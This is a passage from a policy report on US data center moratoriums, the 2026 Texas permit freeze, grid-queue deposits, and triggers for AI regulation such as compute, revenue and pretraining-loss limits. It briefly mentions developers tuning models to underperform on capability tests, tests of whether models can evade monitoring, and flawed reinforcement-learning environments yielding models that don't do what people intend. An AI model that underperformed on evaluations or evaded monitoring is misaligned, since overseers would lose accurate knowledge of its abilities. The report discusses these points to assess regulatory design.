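SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its *Datacenter Industry Model* to cloud companies, chip and equipment vendors, and investors. Many of these customers would like to hear that construction is on schedule, but they also use the data to plan, so consistently overoptimistic forecasts would cost them money. The firm works from property records, permits, power usage and satellite images, which are better evidence than press releases. By November it was more pessimistic about 2028, which is some evidence that it doesn't just reassure its clients. But outsiders can't check its conclusion on each project, and deciding whether a pause will delay a project often takes judgment.

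### Why other counts are so much higher

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, still more than half of the large developments the group began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

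Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, sells its detailed reports on political risk, so it has a commercial reason to find a lot of risk. But the two counts differ mostly because they measure different things.

SemiAnalysis audited moratoriums, while Data Center Watch counted projects that ran into local opposition of any kind. A council can turn down one rezoning request without passing a moratorium, and a developer can give up after a hostile public meeting. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*), so an audit of bans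 alone would have missed most of them.

The two groups also start from different lists of projects. According to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), developers have asked utilities for more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power, mostly for speculative projects. SemiAnalysis leaves out projects it thinks are unlikely to happen.

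Suppose a county has ten proposed data centers, each worth $2 billion. One is under construction, another has a signed customer and needs rezoning next month, and the other eight have no customer or financing. If the county adopts a one-year moratorium, someone could correctly report that it disrupted nine proposals worth $18 billion, or that it delayed one of the two projects likely to open.

The periods also differ. Data Center Watch's larger figure covers the months before moratoriums surged in June, so the restrictions that SemiAnalysis audited in the fall can have stopped few of those 75 projects.

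Dollar totals are also uncertain. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes about half of that total to the third quarter, roughly twice what Relae found for the same three months. Heatmap searched public records and financial information, and considers its figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

| Who counted | Period or date in 2026 | What they counted | Result |
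|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | The same | 45, worth $68 billion |
| Relae, in Johnson | July to September | Projects stopped by community opposition | 16, worth $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Investment canceled after sustained local opposition | About $130 billion |
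| SemiAnalysis, in Barkin and colleagues | September | Capacity in restricted areas that faced delay | 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | October | The same, without the Texas freeze | 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts |

The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap. The $260 billion of canceled projects can't simply be subtracted from that, because their budgets would have covered several years and much of the money may have come from other companies. Still, the comparison shows that local opposition affects a large amount of proposed investment, even if it has barely changed how much capacity will open in 2027.

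### Who owned the blocked projects

These counts don't break down the blocked projects by owner. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and the published account of SemiAnalysis's October audit doesn't name the three delayed projects. Some developers also apply through limited liability companies, which makes the owners harder to identify.

The size of the projects partly shows who they were for. The three in SemiAnalysis's audit average almost 770 megawatts each, more than xAI's first 27 turbines in Southaven could power. Few companies besides the largest technology firms and AI developers could use a site that big, so these projects were probably for them or for developers hoping to lease to them. The projects in Data Center Watch's first-quarter count average about $1.7 billion, far less than xAI's $20 billion Southaven project. But Google's proposal in Hermantown is only slightly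 larger than that average, so a modest budget doesn't prove that a project was speculative. Since most of the power requests are speculative, many of the blocked projects probably were too.

Microsoft is the clearest example of a large company that lost a site to local opposition. Open Signal's *The Social License to Build* reports that Microsoft dropped a planned campus in Caledonia, Wisconsin, but kept building in the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant. Mount Pleasant is home to Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking. It is less certain whether any of Caledonia's capacity moved there, because Microsoft may have intended to build at both sites.

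Smaller companies usually have no alternative site like Mount Pleasant. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment to data centers, reports in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that opposition blocked small projects in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, and North Tonawanda, New York. It argues that the largest companies invest elsewhere when a community refuses. A company with one site has to find new land and apply for power again, perhaps after spending most of its budget. The complaint that AI rules burden small developers is fair here, although a company loses little if its project was only speculative.

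Oracle's $165 billion Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a campus meant to serve OpenAI, faces delays because of local opposition, permitting obstacles and power supply problems. Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost, and OpenAI may get its computing power late. But the three causes overlap, and the campus would have needed the electricity even without local opposition.

Large companies have also changed how they deal with communities. Barkin and colleagues note that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept local projects secret, and that some developers now offer credits toward household electricity bills. Local opposition has been binding on some of the largest companies in the sense that it has changed their behavior, though it has affected the terms on which they build more than how much they build.

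### The votes of November 3

Local opponents are also well organized. By June there were 833 opposition groups in 49 states, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on the November 3 ballot, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

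Before the election, Data Center Watch had tracked measures on zoning, energy and water use, noise, financial guarantees for tax breaks, and voter approval of new projects. A voter-approval rule is potentially much stronger than a moratorium because it needn't expire. It also means a developer can't win approval by persuading a few council members, and judging by the November 3 results, developers would lose most of the votes. But each measure binds only one community, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties.

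The elections for governor could matter more. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity. More than half is in Texas, and Ohio and Georgia have over 20 gigawatts each. Thomas expects pauses rather than permanent bans, because most candidates said a moratorium would last only until new rules were ready. In Ohio, governor-elect Amy Acton would let projects proceed once they met conditions such as paying all their utility costs. She hasn't said whether she would act by executive order, and Republicans control both chambers of the legislature.

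### Capacity due in 2028

Thomas considers the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction less exposed, because the pledges target new construction. SemiAnalysis reaches a similar conclusion for 2027. About three-quarters of the capacity due that year in its top 20 states is already being built, so new restrictions come too late to stop most of it.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028, most of which hasn't broken ground. These projects still need approvals, which a pause in 2027 could delay. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated how much of the 2028 capacity would be in states whose governors wanted a pause. The estimate was roughly 30 gigawatts if the more restrictive candidate won every race, and 5.7 gigawatts if the less restrictive candidate did. Supporters of a pause then won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, so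 the result was probably closer to the higher figure.

Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 2028 forecast, or about 18 gigawatts. That leaves roughly 12 gigawatts at risk elsewhere, a fifth of the national total. If half of that slipped into 2029 because it needed a frozen approval, the country would add about 6 gigawatts, or 10%, less capacity in 2028 than SemiAnalysis expects. That would be far more than the 2.3 gigawatts in the October audit, though the capacity would be delayed rather than cancelled.

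The argument that bans will matter more in 2028 is therefore sound, but it depends mainly on states acting. A developer can avoid a county's ban by building across the county line. Leaving a state usually means starting again with another utility, and Torys warns that backlogs and state reviews can delay a connection by months or years. If several large states pause at once, developers also have fewer places to go.

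Barkin and colleagues are less worried about governors who would make developers pay for grid upgrades or study their water use, because a developer can meet those conditions and carry on. Large companies such as Microsoft can absorb the costs more easily than startups can.

Even a strict pause could help the largest companies in one respect. When a state stops approving new sites, sites that already have permits become more valuable, and the largest companies are best placed to own them or outbid others for them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, would probably pay more for it. A smaller company looking for its first site might not find one it could afford.

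## The Texas freeze on data center permits

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, stopped new data center connections to the state's main power grid until officials audited the proposed projects. On September 21, he also stopped the environmental permits that data centers need to run on their own gas plants. Regulators began issuing those permits again in mid-November, after Abbott lost re-election.

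Most county bans reflect a community's doubts about having a data center nearby. Abbott's audit also had to determine how many of the proposed data centers were real.

### How the queue reached 474 gigawatts

Before a large data center can connect to the grid, the grid operator studies whether the area's power lines and plants can carry the extra load. In most of Texas, the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Projects wait in a queue for this study.

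Joining the queue used to cost almost nothing. According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, a company only had to fill out an information form. Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas energy trade group, said speculators were joining to profit from the boom without doing the work of getting a data center financed, approved and built. ERCOT had no exact count of these speculators.

A place in the queue is valuable because data center companies will pay far more for land that comes with a power connection. Suppose a land dealer sees a 5% chance of selling a site for an extra $40 million because of its place in the queue. That place is worth $2 million on average and takes an afternoon of paperwork to get, so the dealer has good reason to file for ten sites. Companies that intend to build also have reason to file in several places and build wherever they get power first, so one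 real data center can appear in the queue several times.

According to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026), by August the queue held requests from more than 1,800 projects for over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers. The Texas queue was more than seven times the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028.

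The inflated queue also slowed serious developers. ERCOT studied projects one at a time, and by the time it finished a study, new projects had often changed what the local grid needed. The state also had to decide how many power lines to build for customers who might never arrive. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that days before Abbott's order, the lieutenant governor and a state senator urged regulators to reject $33 billion worth of extra-high-voltage lines, which could serve oil and gas operations as well as data centers.

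Texas had already begun to raise the cost of a place in the queue. Under a 2025 state law, SB 6, regulators were writing rules that would require customers of 75 megawatts or more to pay study fees and prove that they control their site, according to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. ERCOT had also started to study projects in groups, beginning with Batch Zero.

### What the audit asks a project to prove

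Abbott announced an audit of all the data centers advancing through the queue. ERCOT then told the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity in Texas, that the audit would cover only the 250 to 300 projects eligible for Batch Zero, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. Those projects asked for 200 gigawatts, about two-fifths of the power requested in the queue. According to Webb, officials thought 65 gigawatts of that was the most likely to be built by 2032. If they were right, an audit that rejected all the capacity that won't be built by then would reject about two-thirds of what it examined.

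Part of the audit checks whether a project is ready to build. The law firm Pillsbury expects developers to need credible evidence of this, such as contracts, purchase commitments and financial documents. This is a good test for speculative projects, because a land dealer can fill out a form for ten sites but can't easily sign a customer or order transformers for each.

The rest of the audit concerns a project's effects on Texans. Abbott wanted developers to disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, cooling systems, owners and efforts to limit harm to local communities. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers, a wider group than Batch Zero (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). But at a legislative hearing on August 19, regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over these effects and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, the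 law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported. A wasteful cooling system is therefore unlikely to cause a developer with signed contracts much trouble in the audit.

Abbott's order changed less than it seemed to. ERCOT had already planned spot checks on the Batch Zero projects, and the order moved those checks to the start of the process and added questions. The developers hadn't expected to learn until spring 2027 how much power they would get. Finishing the audit in December would therefore delay them by some months at most, unless the state used the results to justify a longer pause.

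A developer that fails the audit faces a much harsher penalty than anything in California's SB 53. Abbott said that any project that didn't meet the requirements "must be denied connection" to the grid, which would end a data center project that depends on it. ERCOT aims to file its report on December 10, so nobody can yet count the projects the audit has removed.

### From the grid to the gas plant

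The August order didn't cover data centers that generate their own electricity. Engineers call these on-site power plants "behind the meter" because they sit on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned legislators that pausing grid connections could encourage developers to build more of them, which would be regulatory arbitrage.

Developers were already moving off the grid before the audit order, however. In July, *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) described a 7.65-gigawatt gas project in West Texas whose developer says it has the largest power-generation air permit in the country. For seven weeks, the order still allowed developers to build off the grid.

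On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, to stop approving permits for data center projects.

| Date | What changed | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| August 3, 2026 | Grid connections stopped until the audit was complete | Get a permit for its own gas plant |
| September 21, 2026 | Environmental permits stopped | Build under permits it already held |
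| November 16, 2026 | Environmental permits resumed | Get a permit, but still wait for the grid audit |
| December 10, 2026 (planned) | ERCOT files its report | Wait for a decision on grid connections |
| January 19, 2027 | A new governor, who has promised a longer pause, takes office | Build under permits it already holds, if the new pause spares them |

The freeze seems to have stopped the permits that mattered most to large developers. Cleanview, a research firm that checks the state's air permit database every day, saw no permits for data center gas plants for almost two months, its founder wrote in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). But the groups Public Citizen and FracTracker found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour,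 2026). Both counts can be right, since a permitting action isn't necessarily approval for a new gas plant.

Abbott had tied the freeze to the grid audit, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Yet regulators resumed approvals on November 16, more than three weeks before ERCOT's report was due and 13 days after Abbott lost the election to Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Public Citizen objects in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that they did so without telling the public. The timing suggests politics played a part, but regulators may have decided that they didn't need the audit to judge air pollution.

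### The SpaceX permit

SpaceX, which owns xAI, received one of the first permits after the freeze. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) describes the company's September 8 application to install 35 temporary gas turbines near the Port of Brownsville, with a combined output of about 748 megawatts, and later replace them with eight permanent ones. The site is about 13 miles from the launch pad at Starbase, the company's rocket base. SpaceX hasn't said publicly what the plant will power, but it listed data processing as the site's main industry code in its application, and Thomas describes the site as a data center campus.

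Several facts suggest that SpaceX got its permit because it was prepared, not because the state favored it. The regulator approved 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants for data centers within a few days, and SpaceX's turbines made up only about a quarter of that. The company had also applied for a standard permit, which had a $900 fee. An applicant for this permit registers that its plant meets conditions the state wrote in advance, and the state doesn't review the project case by case.

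The freeze seems to have delayed SpaceX too. Its application never mentioned a data center, which might have given a friendly regulator an excuse to approve it in October. But the permit came about ten weeks after the application, and the freeze covered eight of those weeks. Favoritism remains possible, since 38 other applications for on-site gas plants were still pending, but many large plants need a full review, which takes longer.

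SpaceX did get a head start. Thomas's satellite analysis found that it had begun installing the temporary turbines before it had the permit. Its subsidiary xAI had done the same in Memphis and Southaven, but xAI argued there that temporary turbines needed no permit at all, whereas SpaceX applied for one in Texas. The images don't show whether SpaceX ran the turbines before November.

The application also puts the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below the threshold at which federal rules would treat it as a major source of pollution. Like Nvidia's export chips, the plant falls just under a limit. The rule may still be working, because a plant this big can stay under the threshold only by controlling its exhaust or limiting how much it runs. SpaceX gets an easier permit, and the air in Brownsville should be cleaner than if the same turbines ran without a cap.

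OpenAI has benefited from easier permits too. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that dozens of data centers, including OpenAI's flagship Stargate site in Abilene, built large power sources with little or no public notice. A developer in Texas can therefore avoid delay by choosing equipment and emission limits that qualify for a faster permit, as long as the state is issuing permits.

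### Whom the freeze delayed

The environmental freeze did nothing to remove speculators. It stopped new approvals whether or not an applicant had customers, and it left existing permits in place. Thomas counts 24 gigawatts of on-site gas plants with permits for Texas data centers, including those approved in November, but only about 3 gigawatts are operating or under construction. The other 21 gigawatts are waiting for a developer or customer to move ahead. Some of these projects will be built, but an air permit evidently doesn't prove that a project is serious. Speculators who got their permits before the freeze may even gain from the scarcity of permits.

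Two of the projects waiting for permits are meant for leading AI developers:

- **OpenAI's site in Shackelford County.** Vantage Data Centers is putting up all ten buildings at once. A permit for 709 megawatts covers less than half of the power the campus needs. A replacement permit for 2.6 gigawatts is pending.
- **Anthropic's site in Hubbard, south of Dallas.** Nexus Data Centers has a permit for about 490 megawatts, less than a third of the 1.6 gigawatts planned. Its plant won't connect to any utility, so Anthropic can't fall back on the grid. An application for up to 5.2 gigawatts is pending.

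Before the freeze, the state had expected to issue OpenAI's larger permit on December 15. A full eight-week delay would move it to February 9, three weeks after Hinojosa takes office. Thomas thinks the permit will probably come before then. If it doesn't, the delay could last much longer than eight weeks. He considers Anthropic's project significantly riskier.

These developers have already spent heavily, so delay costs them far more than it costs a speculator. Nexus lined up a $15 billion loan after Google guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments. If Nexus had borrowed the whole amount at 7% interest, an eight-month freeze would cost it $700 million in interest. The true figure would be lower, since builders normally draw loans in stages. A land dealer with a pending application would lose almost nothing over the same period. A freeze is therefore a poor way to discourage speculation,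 because it costs the most to the companies that have committed the most.

*Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that 20% of the US data center pipeline was at risk of delay. The estimate dates from August 6, three days after the grid order and more than six weeks before the environmental freeze. It measures the capacity exposed to delay, and the analysts said the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted. The delay from the grid order alone was probably much smaller than 20%, because the audit turned out to cover less than Abbott had announced and many projects could build their own power plants.

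On November 1, Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged freeze on environmental permits the biggest risk to their forecast. They expected that if permitting restarted around December, the interruption would be fairly short and some projects could absorb it. The freeze would last about eight months if Hinojosa won and kept it until the legislative session ended on May 31, or close to a year if she won and waited for new laws to take effect in late summer.

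Regulators restarted sooner than that, but Hinojosa won and has promised a new pause. A pause from January 19 to May 31 would add more than four months to the eight weeks already lost, so developers have good reason to get their permits first. Thomas expects the state to approve another 6 to 10 gigawatts of on-site gas plants before Hinojosa takes office. The prospect of a strict pause could therefore leave Texas with more permitted capacity in January than it would otherwise have had. The pause would most affect companies like Nexus, whose applications can't get through in time.

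### What a deposit does differently

A deposit can remove speculators from a queue without stopping everyone else. Suppose the grid operator requires $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site, and returns the money only if the customer builds. The table compares the land dealer from earlier with two companies that would use the site themselves. The gain is what each would make from a successful project.

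| Applicant | Chance of building | Expected gain | Expected loss of deposit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land dealer | 5% | 5% × $40 million = $2 million | 95% × $25 million = $23.75 million | −$21.75 million |
| Startup with a customer | 60% | 60% × $100 million = $60 million | 40% × $25 million = $10 million | +$50 million |
| Large cloud company | 90% | 90% × $500 million = $450 million | 10% × $25 million = $2.5 million | +$447.5 million |

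All three would join the queue if there were no deposit, but with one, the dealer drops out unless its chance of success is above 38%. The rule works because the applicants know their own chances better than the grid operator does, and the deposit makes them act on what they know. ERCOT's auditors have to work out those chances from documents.

The deposit barely affects the cloud company, whose project would be worthwhile unless the deposit exceeded $4.5 billion. The company could even reserve a second site as insurance and forfeit $25 million if it didn't build there, which is 0.25% of the cost of a $10 billion campus. The startup is also better off applying, but only if it can raise $25 million and leave it untouched for several years. Raising the deposit would exclude the startup long before it stopped a rich company from hoarding sites.

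AEP Ohio, a utility whose territory includes Columbus, requires long-term payment commitments for the same purpose. Under a tariff that Ohio regulators approved in July 2025, a new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. It must also show that it can afford the commitment, and it must pay a fee if it cancels. Requests reportedly fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

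The drop is strong evidence that many applicants weren't willing to commit money, but it doesn't prove that all of them were speculators. Some may have moved to another utility, decided to generate their own power, or asked for less. A company that needs 300 megawatts but requests 500 to leave room for growth would have to pay for 425, so it has a good reason to request only what it needs. For a utility planning its power lines, a smaller request is nearly as useful as the removal of a fake project.

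The same proportional drop in Texas as in Ohio would still leave about 205 gigawatts in the queue, roughly as much as Batch Zero and three times what officials think is likely to be built by 2032. Texas would need a stricter filter than Ohio's, or the audit would have to remove many of the remaining projects. The audit could act like a deposit if ERCOT required signed contracts and equipment orders, because these cost money to obtain. It would be much weaker if ERCOT accepted letters of interest from possible customers.

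Ohio's tariff wouldn't do much to slow the richest companies either, because a company that can afford the chips can afford the minimum bill. If electricity costs $50 a megawatt-hour, a 500-megawatt data center running constantly uses $600,000 worth a day, and the 85% minimum is $510,000. xAI's $20 billion data center in the Memphis area loses about $11 million in value each day, on the estimate used earlier for its turbines.

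Texas legislators are considering a cost that would grow with the price of the equipment. According to Holland & Knight, a senior member of the House committee that held the August hearing intends to introduce a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers, and expects it to pass. At the state's 6.25% rate, the tax on $10 billion of taxable chips and other equipment would be $625 million, 25 times the deposit in the example. That might persuade even a company like Google to build in a state that kept its exemption, but ERCOT still would not know which of the remaining projects were real.

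## Rules that grow stricter as AI grows more capable

A deposit charged per megawatt grows with the project, but most rules for AI models don't scale this way. SB 53's compute threshold and maximum fine, for example, stay the same however capable the models or rich the companies become. A rule that tightened as models improved would need a trigger, meaning a measurement that determines when a duty starts and to whom it applies.

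### How fast a fixed threshold ages

If better training methods cut the computation needed for any given capability sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years. A developer could get the same capability with a tenth of the computation, 10^25 operations, after ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After 22 months the capability would take no more computation than DeepSeek used for V3.2, and after three years about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of the original number.

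The rate is an assumption. If methods improved only threefold a year, the tenfold drop would take 25 months, and a threshold would still be nine times too high two years after legislators chose it. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret, so a startup may fall behind this schedule by a year or more.

### A compute threshold that moves

Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix, but it doesn't last. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to the EU's 10^25 would offset about 15 months of these improvements.

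A legislature could instead let a regulator update the threshold every year, or write a formula into the law. A formula needs an estimate of how fast training efficiency is improving, and the companies hold most of the evidence. If a regulator assumed that efficiency tripled each year when it actually grew sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

People who call for updated thresholds also disagree about whether they should rise or fall. A threshold meant to track a dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise because the largest training runs keep growing, so a single number can't do both. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, worry about thresholds that stay too low. They recall that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI wanted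 to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Two years later, open models had up to 670 billion, and the rule would have covered almost every developer with a useful product.

Companies can also dispute how much computation counts toward a threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions a compute rule must settle. Does the total include the computation that generated synthetic training data? Does repeated work count twice if a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint? If a model keeps learning from its users after release, when does training end? If a covered model designs a better architecture, does the law cover a small model built on it? Each question has several defensible answers, and a company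 near the threshold would prefer answers that keep it below. States could also answer differently, so a model might fall under one law and outside a nearly identical one.

These disputes matter more than they used to. When governments first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining took roughly 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, outside observers thought the stages after pretraining took 10% to 20%, and they expected that share to rise.

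Some experts and California's 2025 report still defend training compute, which remains useful as a first screen because a developer can estimate it in advance.

### A line relative to the best models

A law could cover any model whose training took at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run so far. Legislators would not have to update this threshold, because it would rise with the largest run. According to Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would cover about the same number of new models each year. It would exempt startups that reach 10^25 operations years after the leading developers did.

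A relative line based on compute would also exempt DeepSeek's V3.2, which nearly matched Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of its compute, while a line based on test scores would cover it. So a relative line should probably compare models' capabilities, which requires an index that developers can't easily manipulate. A company that the rules barely cover could tune a model to do slightly worse on the index's tests. A leader could keep its best model unreleased, so that outsiders would compare everyone with a weaker one.

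A more basic weakness of relative lines is that a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen doesn't become any safer when a better model is released. It may become safer if vaccines, screening of DNA orders and software patches have improved in the meantime, but that depends on governments and other companies doing the work. Relative lines therefore suit duties meant to uncover new dangers, such as outside testing of the newest models, much better than duties that guard against a known danger.

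### Revenue and spending

The venture capital firm a16z wants laws to use revenue to decide which developers they cover. Appenzeller and Perault argue that training costs are a bad guide to a company's size because developers build on each other's work. They estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost goes to research and failed attempts before the final training run. Their best example is a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own larger model. The final run probably cost less than $1,000, but the two companies' research behind it may have cost close to $1 billion. A regulator could defend either figure as the cost of training, whereas revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a company with high revenue can afford the lawyers it needs to comply.

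A size cutoff is a sound way to spare startups, but its effect depends on the amount. A Colorado proposal exempted developers with less than $5 million in revenue, which would cover many startups. Appenzeller and Perault prefer cutoffs like the $100 billion in a Texas proposal, or the $550 billion in a congressional bill on online platforms. Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so even the Texas cutoff would exempt one of the companies with the most capable models in the world.

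Revenue also comes after capability, so a company can spend years building powerful models on investors' money, or give its models away, and have no obligations under the law until customers pay.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, and would apply the rules to companies whose annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level because their products change faster than lawmakers can describe them. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a regulator could know each of them well. Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, is not a natural advocate of heavy regulation, and the proposal would work with light or strict duties.

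A company-level rule would close the gap that opened in California when most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of secret training methods or sabotage by an insider. A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting research between affiliates or recording it as product engineering. Spending on compute would be harder to hide than spending on staff, because a few cloud companies issue most of the bills. But an efficient foreign developer might spend too little to be covered, and an American regulator would struggle to check its books.

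### Testing for the capability itself

All these triggers use size or computation as a proxy for danger. A law could instead require precautions once tests show that a model has a specific ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. Anthropic's safety levels worked this way. Such a trigger would apply to companies of any size and exempt huge models with no dangerous abilities.

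But nobody can test a model before it exists, so this trigger can't determine which developers must take care during training. The test result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer that gives the model one attempt and no tools will measure less ability than an attacker would get from the same model with 40 attempts. If a high result brings expensive duties, the developer has good reason to test less thoroughly.

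### A limit on pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text (Pachocki, 2026).

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss would be (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 4, which means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

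Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. This loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

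Loss, unlike training compute, reflects improvements in training methods. If a company trains twice as efficiently with the same chips, its loss falls and it comes closer to the limit. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone. Sam Altman and METR's Ajeya Cotra also welcomed the idea.

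Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit.

Pretraining loss does not measure what models learn after pretraining. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Reinforcement learning produced most of the difference. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz makes the same point from OpenAI's curve, which shows little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

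A developer can also make its loss worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately crude example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives probability zero to every word containing it, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. To look for such tricks, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to uncover hidden capabilities.

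Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

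Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call the result an overhang. If methods improved sixfold a year during a 12-month limit, a company that then broke the limit, or a thief who had copied its methods, could train a model equivalent to one trained with six times the compute in a single step. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. They still support a loss limit as it stands, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare.

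Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts in different units, so a common limit would need a shared test set. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one fairly easily.

Kaplan would combine loss with a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have commercial reasons to care which measure a limit uses, but the o3 figures come from OpenAI's own data and are strong evidence against using loss alone. Loss would be useful as part of a wider set of measures, because a sudden drop during training is an early sign of a stronger model.

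### Three companies over three years

Suppose three companies use the same training methods, which improve sixfold a year, and each keeps its computation constant. Halden, the imaginary company from earlier, is now a frontier lab that trains its best model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has $5 billion in revenue and spends $4 billion a year on research. An efficient follower uses 2 × 10^25 operations and spends $1.2 billion a year, mostly from investors. Its revenue was $100 million last year and doubles annually. A startup uses 2 × 10^24 operations, spends $40 million and has almost no revenue.

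Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today. Halden already has it. The follower gets it within a year, when the capability needs about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and the startup has it by year 3. The table shows when each trigger would first apply if checked once a year.

| Trigger | Frontier lab | Efficient follower | Startup |
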